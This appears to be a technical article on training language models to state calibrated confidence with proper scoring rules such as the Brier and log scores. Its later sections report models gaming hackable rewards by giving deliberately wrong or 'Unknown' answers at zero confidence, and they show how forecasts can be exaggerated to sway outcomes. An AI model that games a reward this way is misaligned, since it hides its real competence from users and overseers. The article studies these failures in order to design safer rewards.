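# Proper Scoring Rules and Listener-Belief Rewards in Training AI Confidence Reports

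## Credence, stated confidence and the listener's belief

A language model can attach a degree of confidence to its answers, either as a number ("70% sure") or in words ("fairly sure, but worth checking"). Developers can train it to do this well using two basic kinds of reward. One depends on how the stated probability compares with what turns out to be true. The other depends on what a reader, or a stand-in for the reader, comes to believe or do after reading the answer.

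Suppose a user asks a model what year a certain bridge opened. The model answers 1931, to which it assigns a probability of 0.7, and states some level of confidence in the answer. The user, who has no other source, then believes the answer to some degree.

### Three probabilities for one claim

The model's *credence*, p, is the probability it gives to the claim, here 0.7. The *stated confidence*, r, is the probability the model reports, or the one its words stand for. The *induced belief*, b, is the probability the listener gives to the claim after hearing the report. The *listener response function*, f, turns the report into the belief, so b = f(r).

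Researchers have to estimate a model's credence, p, because they can't read it directly from the neural network. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) used the probabilities that a model put on the answer letters of a multiple-choice question. For short answers, they asked the model whether its own answer was true or false and took the probability it put on "true". Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, prefer a behavioural definition, under which a model is confident in an answer if it would probably give the same one when asked again. These measures can disagree, and the theory simply assumes that some p exists. The 0.7 in the bridge example reflects the predictor's limited information, since the answer "1931" is either right or wrong once the model has written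 it, as Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Binary Rewards*.

Now keep p at 0.7 and vary the report and the listener:

| Report and listener | p | r | b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest report, face-value listener | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Overstated report, face-value listener | 0.7 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Honest report, discounting listener | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Overstated report, discounting listener | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.7 |

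A face-value listener adopts the stated number unchanged, so f(r) = r, and any overstatement by the model carries over in full to the listener's belief. The discounting listener in this example has met overconfident chatbots before and moves every number halfway towards 0.5: f(r) = 0.5 + (r − 0.5)/2. An honest report of 0.7 then produces a belief of only 0.6. In the last line, the model overstates its confidence, the listener discounts it, and the resulting belief exactly matches the model's credence. This counts as a success if the aim is for the belief, rather than the report, to match the credence.

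Real listeners have more complicated response functions than either of these, because they react to the whole message, not only to a number in it. In *LACIE*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) distinguish explicit markers of confidence, such as a percentage or "I'm very sure", from implicit ones, such as an authoritative tone or a wealth of detail. Some of the detail they found was invented, such as a model's claim to remember watching a film in the cinema.

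Steyvers and colleagues measured how such messages affect people. Their 301 participants saw a question with a model's answer and explanation, but not the model's internal probability, and estimated the chance that the answer was right. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o, which are all old now, though the findings about people are less dated. In the paper's introductory illustration, the model's probability for its answer is 0.46 and the reader's is 0.95. Participants' belief rose as the wording went from "not sure" to "somewhat sure" to "sure". But it also rose with the length of the explanation, and longer explanations did not make people better at telling right answers from wrong ones. So b can change while p and the explicit hedge stay the same.

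### Calibration, and how to achieve it uselessly

No one can check a single report of 0.7 against a single outcome, but it is possible to check many reports together. A forecaster is *calibrated* if the claims it gives probability x turn out true a fraction x of the time. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) recounts the statistician Dawid's version for weather forecasts, in which it should rain on about 70% of the days with a 70% forecast of rain.

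The usual summary number is the *expected calibration error*, or ECE. To compute it, sort the forecasts into bins of similar stated confidence. In each bin, take the gap between the average stated confidence and the share of claims that were true. Then average the gaps, giving each bin a weight in proportion to the number of forecasts in it:

ECE = Σ (forecasts in bin / all forecasts) × |share true in bin − average stated confidence in bin|

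*Binary Classifier Calibration* (2014) contains an early version with ten bins. The table below shows three invented forecasters, each judging the same twenty claims, fourteen of which are true. Each stated value gets its own bin.

| Forecaster | Stated confidence | Claims | True | Share true | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 10 | 8 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| A | 0.8 | 5 | 3 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| A | 0.6 | 5 | 3 | 0.6 | 0 |
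| B | 0.7 | 20 | 14 | 0.7 | 0 |
| C | 0.9 | 10 | 9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| C | 0.5 | 10 | 5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Forecaster A has an ECE of (10/20 × 0.1) + (5/20 × 0.2) + (5/20 × 0) = 0.10. B and C both have an ECE of zero. For comparison, *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) found values consistently above 0.3 for base models on mathematics problems, mostly from overconfidence. ECE does not show whether a forecaster is overconfident or underconfident, and it depends on the choice of bins. In *Understanding Model Calibration*, Pavlovic (2025) sorts nine forecasts into five bins and then into ten, which leaves half of the ten empty.

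Forecaster B is the larger problem. It states 0.7 every time because it has found that about 70% of its answers are right. Its reports are perfectly calibrated, but they don't tell the listener which answers to trust. On the bridge question, 0.7 happens to match B's credence, but on the next question p might be 0.3 and B would still report 0.7. Weather forecasters have long known about this problem. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) notes that the overall frequency of an event is always a reliable forecast of it, though few people would call it informative.

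Suppose six of the twenty answers are wrong and the user has time to look up ten of the twenty. With C's reports, the user checks the ten claims at 0.5 and catches five of the six errors. B's reports give no basis for choosing, so the user checks ten at random and catches three errors on average. With A's reports, the user checks every claim below 0.9 and catches four. A's reports are therefore more useful here than B's, even though A is the only miscalibrated forecaster of the three.

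B lacks *resolution*, the extent to which the reports separate true claims from false ones, which papers on language models often call discrimination. *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) combines the two demands by asking for predictions that are as sharp, or concentrated, as possible while staying calibrated. A common measure of resolution is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen right answer carries higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5. B scores 0.5, A about 0.62 and C about 0.74.

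A score like C's is realistic but not very good. Yona and colleagues collected published scores for models answering factual questions and found most of them between 0.70 and 0.85. They also simulated a well-calibrated model with an AUROC of 0.71 and a 25% error rate. To cut its error rate to 5% by withholding doubtful answers, the model had to discard 52% of its correct answers.

Calibration and resolution can be measured for beliefs as well as reports, and the results can differ for the same set of answers. On the multiple-choice questions that Steyvers and colleagues used, GPT-3.5's internal probabilities had an AUROC of 0.75. The beliefs of people who read its default explanations had an AUROC of 0.59 and were much worse calibrated, so the explanations did not convey some of the model's information about its own reliability.

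An honest model can still be miscalibrated. Its stated confidence r equals its credence p, but p itself may be inaccurate. For example, the model may honestly report 0.7 for a set of answers of which only half are correct.

### What reinforcement learning does with a reward

Reinforcement learning trains a model from scores instead of worked examples. The model writes one or more responses to a question, a reward function gives each response a number, and an update to the model's parameters makes the responses with above-average rewards more probable and the others less so. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes a basic algorithm in which the size of the update for each response depends on its reward minus a baseline, typically the average reward of comparable responses. Suppose the model answers "1931" several times, with a stated confidence of 0.5, 0.7 or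 0.99. If the responses with 0.99 earn a little more than the rest over many such questions, the model will come to report 0.99 habitually. The model need not know that a reward exists, or want it. The optimum of a reward matters so much because training pushes the report towards it. When p is 0.7, for example, training pushes the report towards the value of r that earns the most on average at that p.

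Training may not bring a model to the optimum of its reward. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared two snapshots of the same model from different points in its early training, both of which got 3.5% of a set of arithmetic problems right. Under the same reward for correct answers, the best run from one snapshot reached 8.5% and the best run from the other reached 55%. Some models improved under rewards assigned at random. The optimum therefore shows which way the reward pushes a model, but how far the model moves depends a good deal on the model itself.

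### Why a reward for correctness leaves doubt unpaid

The standard reward for training models to reason pays 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. In the bridge case the expected reward is

0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7

and r does not appear in it. The model earns the same on average whether it states 0.7, 0.99 or 0.1. In the scheme that Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, use to classify rewards, this one counts as only weakly satisfactory, because the honest report is among the best options but so is every other report. Damani and colleagues make the same complaint from the other end: a lucky guess and a well-founded answer get equal pay.

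Saying "I don't know" lowers a model's expected score. Graders usually mark it as wrong, so it gets 0, while answering "1931" gets 0.7 on average. Even a model with a credence of 0.05 should guess, since its expected score is 0.05 rather than 0. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never optimal under right-or-wrong grading, whatever the test-taker believes about the answer. They focus on the benchmarks companies use to compare finished models, but the same arithmetic applies to a training reward. On one such benchmark, SimpleQA, OpenAI's o4-mini had slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, although o4-mini got more than three quarters of the questions wrong and GPT-5-mini, which often abstained, made far fewer errors.

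Indifference to r does not imply that the stated number will rise or fall, only that nothing will hold it down if something else in training pushes it up. The lack of restraint matters because *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* found that models do tend to grow more overconfident under this reward.

### Where else a reward can attach

For the stated confidence to matter in training, the reward has to depend on it, either directly or through its effect on the listener. The reward can score the report r against the truth with a *proper scoring rule*, a formula that gives the highest reward on average when the model reports its honest probability. It can instead score the listener's belief b against the truth, so that the model gets more reward when the user ends up with high belief in right answers and low belief in wrong ones. Or it can depend on the listener's action or approval, as in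 reinforcement learning from human feedback, where the reward comes from a second model trained to predict which responses people prefer.

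## Why a proper scoring rule makes the honest probability optimal

A scoring rule for a yes-or-no claim consists of two payments. A model that reports r gets S(r, 1) if the claim turns out true and S(r, 0) if it turns out false. With credence p, its expected reward is

p × S(r, 1) + (1 − p) × S(r, 0)

The rule is *proper* if, at every p, reporting r = p earns at least as much on average as any other report. It is *strictly proper* if the honest report earns more on average than any other. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) traces the name to Winkler and Murphy in 1968 and the idea at least as far back as Good in 1952. The usual reward for correctness is proper but not strictly proper, because it ignores r.

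### The Brier score

The best-known strictly proper rule comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, complained that people had argued for more than half a century about how to verify forecasts, partly because they could not agree on a scale of goodness. The scale that now carries Brier's name is the squared difference between the report and the outcome, with the outcome coded 1 for true and 0 for false. (The original version adds up the squared errors for "true" and for "false", which doubles every figure and changes nothing else.) Lower is better, so as a reward it takes a minus sign:

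expected reward = −[p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r²]

Multiplying out the bracket gives p − 2pr + r². Adding and subtracting p² turns this into

expected reward = −(r − p)² − p(1 − p)

The second term does not contain r, so the report can't affect it. The first term is zero when r = p and negative otherwise. The honest report is therefore the unique best one, and misreporting costs exactly (r − p)², in either direction. For the bridge answer, with p = 0.7:

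| Report r | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward | Cost of misreporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | −0.09 | −0.49 | −0.21 | 0 |
| 0.9 | −0.01 | −0.81 | −0.25 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | −0.30 | 0.09 |

A report of 1 scores better than the honest report seven times out of ten. Its average score is still worse, because it scores so much worse in the other three cases.

Because the gap between the stated and honest probabilities is squared, a small misreport also barely worsens the expected score. Stating 0.75 instead of 0.7 worsens it by only 0.0025, or 0.25% of the range between the best and worst possible scores.

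### Logarithms and straight lines

For a reported probability r, the log score gives a reward of ln r if the claim is true and ln(1 − r) if it is false. If the model's honest probability is p, the expected reward is p ln r + (1 − p) ln(1 − r). Its slope in r is p/r − (1 − p)/(1 − r), which is zero only at r = p. Language models already train on this rule, since the cross-entropy loss for predicting the next word is the log score with the sign reversed.

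The two rules penalize errors differently. At p = 0.7, a report that is 0.2 too high or too low reduces the expected Brier reward by 0.04. Under the log score, a report of 0.9 reduces the expected reward by 0.15 and a report of 0.5 reduces it by 0.08. A report of 1 has an expected reward of minus infinity because the answer might be wrong. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023) give a real case in *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers*: a Korean agency's solar flare forecasts have an infinitely bad average log score, although their Brier score is better than that of a rival from Trinity College Dublin. They also quote the economist Selten, who objected to a rule that treats mistakenly reporting a probability of zero as "an unforgivable sin". People who train models with the log score often clip the reported probabilities near 0 and 1.

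The simplest rule one might think of is neither of these. It pays r if the claim is true and 1 − r if it is false, so that confidence in a right answer earns more and confidence in a wrong one earns less. The expected reward is

pr + (1 − p)(1 − r) = (1 − p) + (2p − 1)r

The expected score is a straight line in r, so the best report is always at one end. If p is above 0.5, the model should report 1, and if p is below 0.5, it should report 0. At p = 0.7, the honest report of 0.7 has an expected score of 0.58, while a report of 1 has an expected score of 0.70. Roth (2024), in *Incentivizing Truthful Forecasting with Proper Scoring Rules*, imagines paying a gambler this way for an election forecast and points out that the buyer learns only who the gambler thinks will win.

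Measuring error as the absolute difference between report and outcome amounts to the same rule. Levinstein (2017), in *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility*, applies it to an urn with one red, one green and one blue ball. A forecaster who gives each colour a probability of 1/3 has a total error of 4/3, whichever ball comes out. A forecaster who gives every colour a probability of zero has a total error of only 1. Tan and colleagues cite a recent reward for language models that uses the absolute difference from a smoothed accuracy rate, and they note that it is not proper.

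### Tangents and bets

One picture covers every proper rule. Let G(p) be the average reward of an honest model with credence p, which for the Brier score is −p(1 − p). Now fix a report r and let p vary. The average reward for that report is a straight line in p, because it is a weighted average of two fixed payments. Under a proper rule, the line for r meets the curve G at p = r, where the report is honest, and never rises above it. So each line is a tangent and the curve is convex, meaning that it bends upwards. The converse also holds, since the tangents of any convex curve define a proper rule. Savage described the result in 1971, and Gneiting and Raftery prove it rigorously:

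S(r, 1) = G(r) + (1 − r)G′(r)

S(r, 0) = G(r) − rG′(r)

Here G′ is the slope of the curve. The expected score lost by misreporting is the height of the curve above the tangent. For a report of 0.9 under the Brier score, the tangent drawn at 0.9 has a height of −0.25 at p = 0.7, and the curve has a height of −0.21. The difference is the 0.04 in the table.

The picture also shows what is wrong with the linear rule. Its honest reward, p² + (1 − p)², is convex, but the lines cut through its curve. Replacing each line with a tangent changes the payments to 1 − 2(1 − r)² and 1 − 2r², which is the Brier score doubled and shifted by a constant.

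Schervish's representation, from *A general method for comparing probability assessors* (1989), explains the same rules through decisions. *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009) credits an earlier form of it to Shuford and colleagues in 1966. Levinstein introduces it with a woman deciding whether to carry an umbrella. Given how much she dislikes getting wet and carrying an umbrella needlessly, she should take it if the chance of rain is above 2/5. On a convenient scale, she loses 3/5 if she leaves it at home on a wet day and 2/5 if she carries it on a dry day. Her loss is a proper scoring rule for the forecast, but not a strictly proper one, because forecasts of 0.5 and 0.9 lead her to the same action and so to the same loss.

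In general, a bet with threshold q goes ahead if r is above q. Staying out when the claim is true costs 1 − q, and going in when it is false costs q. A user who acts only on answers above some level of confidence faces one such bet. Now combine the bets at all thresholds between 0 and 1, with a weight m(q) for how much each one matters:

loss if true = ∫ (1 − q) m(q) dq, from r to 1

loss if false = ∫ q m(q) dq, from 0 to r

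Apart from technical exceptions, every proper rule has this form. It is strictly proper if every stretch of thresholds has some weight. With equal weights, m(q) = 1, the integrals are (1 − r)²/2 and r²/2, half the Brier score. (Dimitriadis and colleagues double the stake of each bet, so equal weights give them the full score.)

The bets also show how a misreport leads to a loss. If p is 0.7 and r is 0.9, the report leads to the wrong choice only at thresholds between 0.7 and 0.9. A wrong choice at threshold q loses q − 0.7 on average. Adding up these losses from 0.7 to 0.9 gives 0.02, again half of the Brier loss caused by the misreport.

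Choosing a rule therefore means choosing which thresholds matter. The log score weights a threshold q by 1/(q(1 − q)), which grows without limit as q approaches 0 or 1. This suits questions such as whether a house will burn down, because, as Levinstein notes, probabilities of 0.01 and 0.0001 call for quite different insurance. In the solar flare data, the Dublin forecasts lead to smaller losses at thresholds up to about 0.3 and the Korean ones at thresholds above 0.5, so neither is better for every user, and the choice of rule can reverse their ranking.

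*Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) applies the idea to AI agents that estimate their chance of completing a task. One of its rules has weights proportional to q(1 − q)³, which peak at a threshold of 0.25. The rule is meant to heavily penalize reporting a high chance of success on a task that then fails. By the formulas above, it does so only in part. If the weights add up to 1, an agent with a credence of 0.1 that reports 0.3 loses about 0.04, twice as much as under equal weights. But an agent with a credence of 0.7 that reports 0.9 loses about 0.002, less than a tenth as much as under equal weights. So the rule discourages overstatement on tasks that will probably fail, but does very little to discourage it at high probabilities, where much of language models' overconfidence occurs.

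### Calibration and resolution in one number

The same algebra works for a batch of claims. Take all the claims with the same stated confidence r, and let s be the share of them that are true. Their average Brier score is (r − s)² + s(1 − s), which is the earlier formula with s in place of p. Averaging over all the groups and rearranging gives a split that Murphy published in 1973:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + base uncertainty

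The calibration error is the average of (r − s)², weighted by group size, so it is like the ECE but with squared gaps. Resolution is the average squared distance between each group's s and the overall share of true claims. Base uncertainty is the overall share true times the overall share false, which is the score a forecaster would get by reporting the overall share true as the confidence for every claim. The table below applies the split to the previous section's three forecasters, who judged twenty claims, fourteen of them true. Forecaster A used three levels of confidence (0.9 for ten claims, 0.8 for five and 0.6 for five), so its calibration error is (10/20 × 0.1²) + (5/20 × 0.2²) + (5/20 × 0²) = 0.015.

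| Forecaster | Calibration error | Resolution | Base uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.015 | 0.010 | 0.21 | 0.215 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.210 |
| C | 0 | 0.040 | 0.21 | 0.170 |

C scores much better than B, although both are perfectly calibrated. A strictly proper rule thus also rewards a model for distinguishing its more reliable answers from its less reliable ones, so the model can't earn the best score by always stating its average accuracy.

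But A comes last, behind B, even though A's reports helped the user decide which answers to check and B's did not, because A's calibration error outweighs its resolution. Relabelling A's reports of 0.9 as 0.8 and its reports of 0.8 as 0.6, while leaving its accurate reports of 0.6 alone, would lower A's score to 0.20 and put A ahead of B. The solar flare forecasts are a real example. Using an automatic grouping method, Dimitriadis and colleagues put the Dublin forecasts at 0.034 for calibration error and 0.052 for resolution, and the Korean ones at 0.007 and 0.035. The Dublin forecasts separate flare days from quiet days better but have the worse total score, 0.193 against 0.184. The parts are worth examining as well as the total, since miscalibration is often easy to repair afterwards and a lack of resolution is not.

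A forecaster can't change the base uncertainty, which depends on the weather or the sun. But a model that chooses its answers as well as its confidence can change it, even by giving worse answers, so training rewards have to be designed to guard against that.

### Other stakes, and reports that change the outcome

This argument assumes that the report affects the model's reward only through the score. Gneiting and Raftery note that a proper rule stays proper if we add a reward that depends only on the outcome. But if the added reward rises with the report itself, even slightly, the best report under the Brier score will be above p, because small misreports barely change the expected score. Levinstein assumes away the similar human case, in which a person may benefit from having a high credence that their colleagues like them, whether or not they do.

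The report must also not affect the outcome. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that McCarthy stated this condition explicitly in a 1956 paper, while most later work takes it for granted. The condition holds for the bridge, since no statement about the year it opened can change that year. It may fail for a public forecast of share prices. Researchers call a prediction *performative* if making it changes the chance that it comes true.

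Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the example of a newspaper's AI that forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers see the forecast and decide whether to withdraw their money. Let h(r) be the probability of a run after the AI has published r, and suppose that

h(r) = 0.7 + 0.3(r − 0.7)

so that each extra percentage point in the forecast adds 0.3 of a point to the risk. Only one forecast is honest in the sense of being correct once published, namely 0.7. It has an expected Brier loss of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. If the AI publishes 0.85 instead, the probability of a run rises to 0.745. The loss is then (0.85 − 0.745)² for the inaccuracy plus 0.745 × 0.255 for the remaining uncertainty, 0.201 in all. Exaggerating is better, and 0.85 is in fact the optimum. The forecast has made the event more certain,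 and that gain is larger than the penalty for being wrong about it.

The same thing can happen under any strictly proper rule. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for each such rule there are cases where only one forecast is honest and another scores higher. Under fairly mild assumptions about how forecasts influence events, the highest-scoring forecast is almost never honest. In 948 simulated random cases with five possible outcomes and Brier scoring, they found an average distance of 0.10 between the highest-scoring forecast and the true probabilities. These cases are simplified, with forecasts influencing events linearly, so the figure gives only a rough idea of the size of the problem.

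Requiring honest forecasts doesn't fully solve the problem either. In their own version of the bank example, three forecasts (0.1, 0.6 and 0.9) would each prove correct, with expected Brier losses of 0.09, 0.24 and 0.09. An AI restricted to honest forecasts would therefore still avoid 0.6, and would have no preference between 0.1 and 0.9, even though the bank probably survives in one case and probably fails in the other.

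Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, had already shown that proper rules can reward manipulation, and constructed a simple class of rules that avoid it in a model with audits. Oesterheld and colleagues show that for yes-or-no events with a known limit on the forecaster's influence, a suitable rule can make the dishonesty as small as desired, but that no rule can do this with three or more outcomes. Even in the yes-or-no case, the rule must make errors at some probabilities matter exponentially more than errors at others.

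A more practical remedy keeps the rule and changes the training procedure. Each round holds the outcome probabilities fixed at the values the last forecast produced, finds the best forecast for those probabilities, and publishes it. Starting from 0.85, the bank forecast moves to 0.745, 0.714 and 0.704, and settles at 0.7. Training on questions with settled answers is simpler still where possible, because no report can influence those answers.

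### A judge's verdict as the label

The formulas set the outcome to 1 if the claim is true, but in training the outcome is whatever label the grader supplies. Tan and colleagues define their reward using a function that decides whether an answer is correct, and they assume that each question has a well-defined set of correct answers. Oesterheld and colleagues likewise assume that someone can judge the truth objectively. When a person or another model does the judging, the proof still holds, but the best report is the probability that the judge will mark the answer correct rather than the probability that it is correct.

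Suppose the judge of the bridge answer accepts 95% of right answers and 40% of wrong but plausible ones. The probability of a favourable verdict is

0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.40 = 0.785

Under a strictly proper rule, the model scores best on average by reporting 0.785. If it reports its credence in the claim, 0.7, it loses about 0.007 per answer. Training would therefore teach the model to overstate its confidence even though the scoring rule has no flaw. The more often a judge marks a certain kind of wrong answer as correct, the more confidence the model must state in answers of that kind to score best.

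Random errors in an answer key instead pull the best reports towards 0.5. If 5% of the labels are wrong, regardless of the correct answer, the best report is 0.941 for a credence of 0.99 and 0.68 for a credence of 0.7. No report should exceed 0.95.

Sometimes the designer wants to know the verdict itself. *Optimization of Scoring Rules* (Li, Hartline and colleagues, 2022) describes a peer-grading scheme in which students review each other's work and forecast the marks that the teaching staff would give. The staff's marks are the standard there, so it makes sense to ask students to forecast them. With factual claims, a forecast of the verdict tracks the truth only as well as the judge does.

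The two problems can also combine. If the judge sees the stated confidence and tends to accept confident answers, r influences the label just as the newspaper's forecast influences the bank. With the numbers from that example, the optimal report is 0.85 when an honest forecast of the verdict would be 0.7. Hiding the stated number from the judge removes this influence but not the judge's ordinary mistakes, and a confident tone in the answer may have the same effect as the number.

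### From the best report to a trained model

A proper scoring rule makes it optimal to report one's actual credence, even when that credence is poorly informed. Neyman, Noarov and Weinberg (2021), in *Binary Scoring Rules that Incentivize Precision*, compare two people who must state the probability that a biased coin will land heads. One has never tossed the coin and says 1/2. The other has tossed it so often that they know its bias exactly, and they report that. Both reports are honest, so each is optimal for the person making it under any proper rule.

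The second person does earn more on average, because the curve G is convex. Suppose that checking a source would raise the model's credence in "1931" to 0.95 with probability 2/3, or lower it to 0.2 with probability 1/3. The average credence is still 0.7, but the expected Brier loss falls from 0.21 to 0.085. The model gains 0.125 by checking, so it does better not to check if the search lowers its reward by more than that, for instance through a penalty on long responses.

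The size of this gain depends on the rule. Neyman and colleagues derive an index that ranks rules when tossing the coin takes little effort, and find the rule that ranks best. Li and colleagues show that for a particular task, the Brier score can be arbitrarily worse at rewarding effort than the best rule with the same range of payments. But when the designer doesn't know how informative the effort will be, the Brier score comes within a constant factor of the best available rule.

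Training also differs from the theory in a way that can help, because the theory averages the reward over the forecaster's own credence, while reinforcement learning averages it over actual outcomes. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.7 in each of a thousand answers that it can't tell apart, and only half of them are right. Given its credence, the model should report 0.7, but reports of 0.5 will get a higher average reward, so training pushes its reports towards 0.5. A scoring-rule reward can therefore correct an overconfident model's stated probability while its credence, measured in some other way, stays the same.

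Training may stop short of the optimum partly because reports near the honest one earn almost the same average reward. At p = 0.7, a report of 0.75 scores better than the honest report in 70% of cases and worse by 0.0025 on average. It would take roughly 1,300 scored answers for that average loss to reach twice its standard error. Tan and colleagues trained models with a range of rewards under which the honest report is always among the best. The models tended to end up more overconfident when the reward penalized overstatement less than understatement, and more underconfident when it did the reverse.

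## Training models to state probabilities with scoring-rule rewards

Unlike a weather forecaster, a language model chooses what it forecasts, so it can also score well by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating a low probability. If the reward is the Brier score alone, an honest report on "1931" with p = 0.7 earns −0.21 on average. If the model instead answers that the bridge opened in the year 3000 and states a confidence of 0, it earns 0, the highest possible reward, because the answer is certainly wrong and the forecast is therefore perfect.

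A model rewarded only by a scoring rule can learn to give wrong answers with zero confidence. Damani and colleagues started with a version of Qwen2.5-7B that got 63% of questions right on HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. After they trained it further on the Brier score alone, its accuracy fell to zero. It gave empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0, so its Brier score and its ECE were both perfect. Tan and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B, on either the Brier score or the log score alone, and its accuracy ended at 0.03% or less on every dataset.

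### Paying for the answer as well

The simplest repair is to pay for correctness too. RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), the method that Damani and colleagues propose, pays 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and then subtracts the squared error of the stated confidence. The correctness payment doesn't depend on r, so the honest report is still the best one for any given answer. With an honest report, the average reward is

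p − p(1 − p) = p²

which rises with p. "1931" earns 0.49 on average. A rival year with a credence of 0.2 would earn 0.04, and a deliberate error earns 0. The best policy is therefore to give the answer most likely to be right and to state its probability honestly.

The balance between the two terms matters a great deal. If the Brier term counts double, the average reward for an honest report becomes

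p − 2p(1 − p) = 2p² − p

This is negative whenever p is below 0.5, while a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 still gets a reward of 0. Adding the log score to the correctness reward makes the problem worse, because the average reward is then p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p), which is negative for any p below about 0.65.

| Reward | Honest average | At p = 0.7 | At p = 0.3 | Deliberate error |
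|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier alone | −p(1 − p) | −0.21 | −0.21 | 0 |
| Correctness + Brier | p² | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0 |
| Correctness + 2 × Brier | 2p² − p | 0.28 | −0.12 | 0 |
| Correctness + log | p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p) | 0.09 | −0.31 | 0 |

Rewards like the last two are hackable, and the flaw is harder to spot than with the Brier score alone because it causes trouble only on questions the model finds difficult. The deliberate error often looks innocent. Tan and colleagues' model, for example, began answering "Unknown" with a confidence of 0, which the grader marked wrong. The point at which the model gives up is an accident of the formula, even if one could call the behavior sensible abstention. A model that has stopped attempting hard questions also gets no chance to learn how to answer them.

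### When a reward is safe

Tan and colleagues set three general conditions for a safe reward. Let S(r, 1) be the total reward for a right answer with stated confidence r, and S(r, 0) the total for a wrong one. First, raising r should never lower S(r, 1) or raise S(r, 0). Second, the reward should be proper. Third, G(p), the average reward for honestly reporting a probability p of being right, should never fall as p rises, so that a better answer never gets a lower average reward.

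The tangent picture makes the last requirement easy to check. For a proper rule, the slope of G at p is S(p, 1) − S(p, 0). The curve bends upwards, so its slope is smallest at p = 0. We therefore only need to check that a right answer gets at least as much reward as a wrong one at zero confidence. Under RLCR both get 0, so the reward just meets the requirement, and any weight above 1 on the Brier term would make it fail. With a weight of 2, a right answer at zero confidence gets −1 and a wrong one gets 0. With the log score, the right answer gets minus infinity.

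Damani and colleagues show that, for any bounded proper scoring rule, a large enough reward for correctness removes the incentive to give a deliberately wrong answer. No finite correctness reward does this for the log score at every probability, but giving the log score a small weight confines the problem to very low credences. With a weight of about 0.19, a deliberate error increases the expected reward only when the credence is below about 0.013.

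A different starting point leads to the same family of rewards. Kalai and colleagues, who showed that right-or-wrong grading never favours abstaining, propose telling the test-taker a confidence threshold t. A right answer then earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t). The expected score for answering is positive only if p is above t. At a threshold of 0.5, a mistake loses 1 point, so the expected score for answering "1931" is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, and the model should answer. At 0.75, a mistake loses 3 points, so the expected score is 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2, and the model should abstain.

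Now let the model state a confidence r once, and treat it as sitting this quiz at every threshold, answering wherever t is below r. If w(t) is the weight on each threshold, the totals are

reward if right = ∫ w(t) dt, from 0 to r

reward if wrong = −∫ w(t) t/(1 − t) dt, from 0 to r

Setting w(t) = 2(1 − t) gives a reward of 1 − (1 − r)² for a right answer and −r² for a wrong one, which is the RLCR reward. Tan and colleagues prove that every safe reward is a mixture of such quizzes, plus fixed amounts for right and wrong answers, where the amount for a right answer is at least as large. A mixture of quizzes is safe because a model that states zero confidence abstains on all of them and gets 0, while at any higher confidence a right answer never scores below 0 and a wrong one never scores above it.

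RLCR gives less weight to quizzes with higher thresholds, which have harsher penalties. Equal weights would give a reward of r for a right answer and r + ln(1 − r) for a wrong one, so the penalty for a wrong answer would grow without limit as the stated confidence r approaches 1.

### Do models exploit hackable rewards?

They sometimes do. Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on four datasets and split the test questions by difficulty. One dataset was a version of HotpotQA with two of the source paragraphs removed at random, which leaves some questions answerable only from memory. Accuracy on it was as follows:

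| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness + Brier | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness + 2 × Brier | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness + log | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

Doubling the Brier term reduced the model's right answers by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones. The formula predicts this pattern, and the log score, which has the higher threshold, caused a larger drop. A developer who looked only at calibration might well miss the lost answers.

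Results varied across the other datasets. On DeepMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, both hackable rewards drove accuracy to practically zero. On BigMath, doubling the Brier term made almost no difference, even on hard problems that the model solved only about a third of the time. On the original HotpotQA, neither hackable reward did much harm. Damani and colleagues also found that results with the log score varied by task. In a toy task, the model was given up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and had to predict the next one, with −1 available as an invalid answer. Under correctness plus log, it answered −1 with confidence 0 almost every time and got nothing right. With the Brier score instead, it reached 34.4% accuracy. But on HotpotQA, the log version kept an accuracy of 59.5%, against 62.1% for the Brier version, and showed no sign of deliberate errors.

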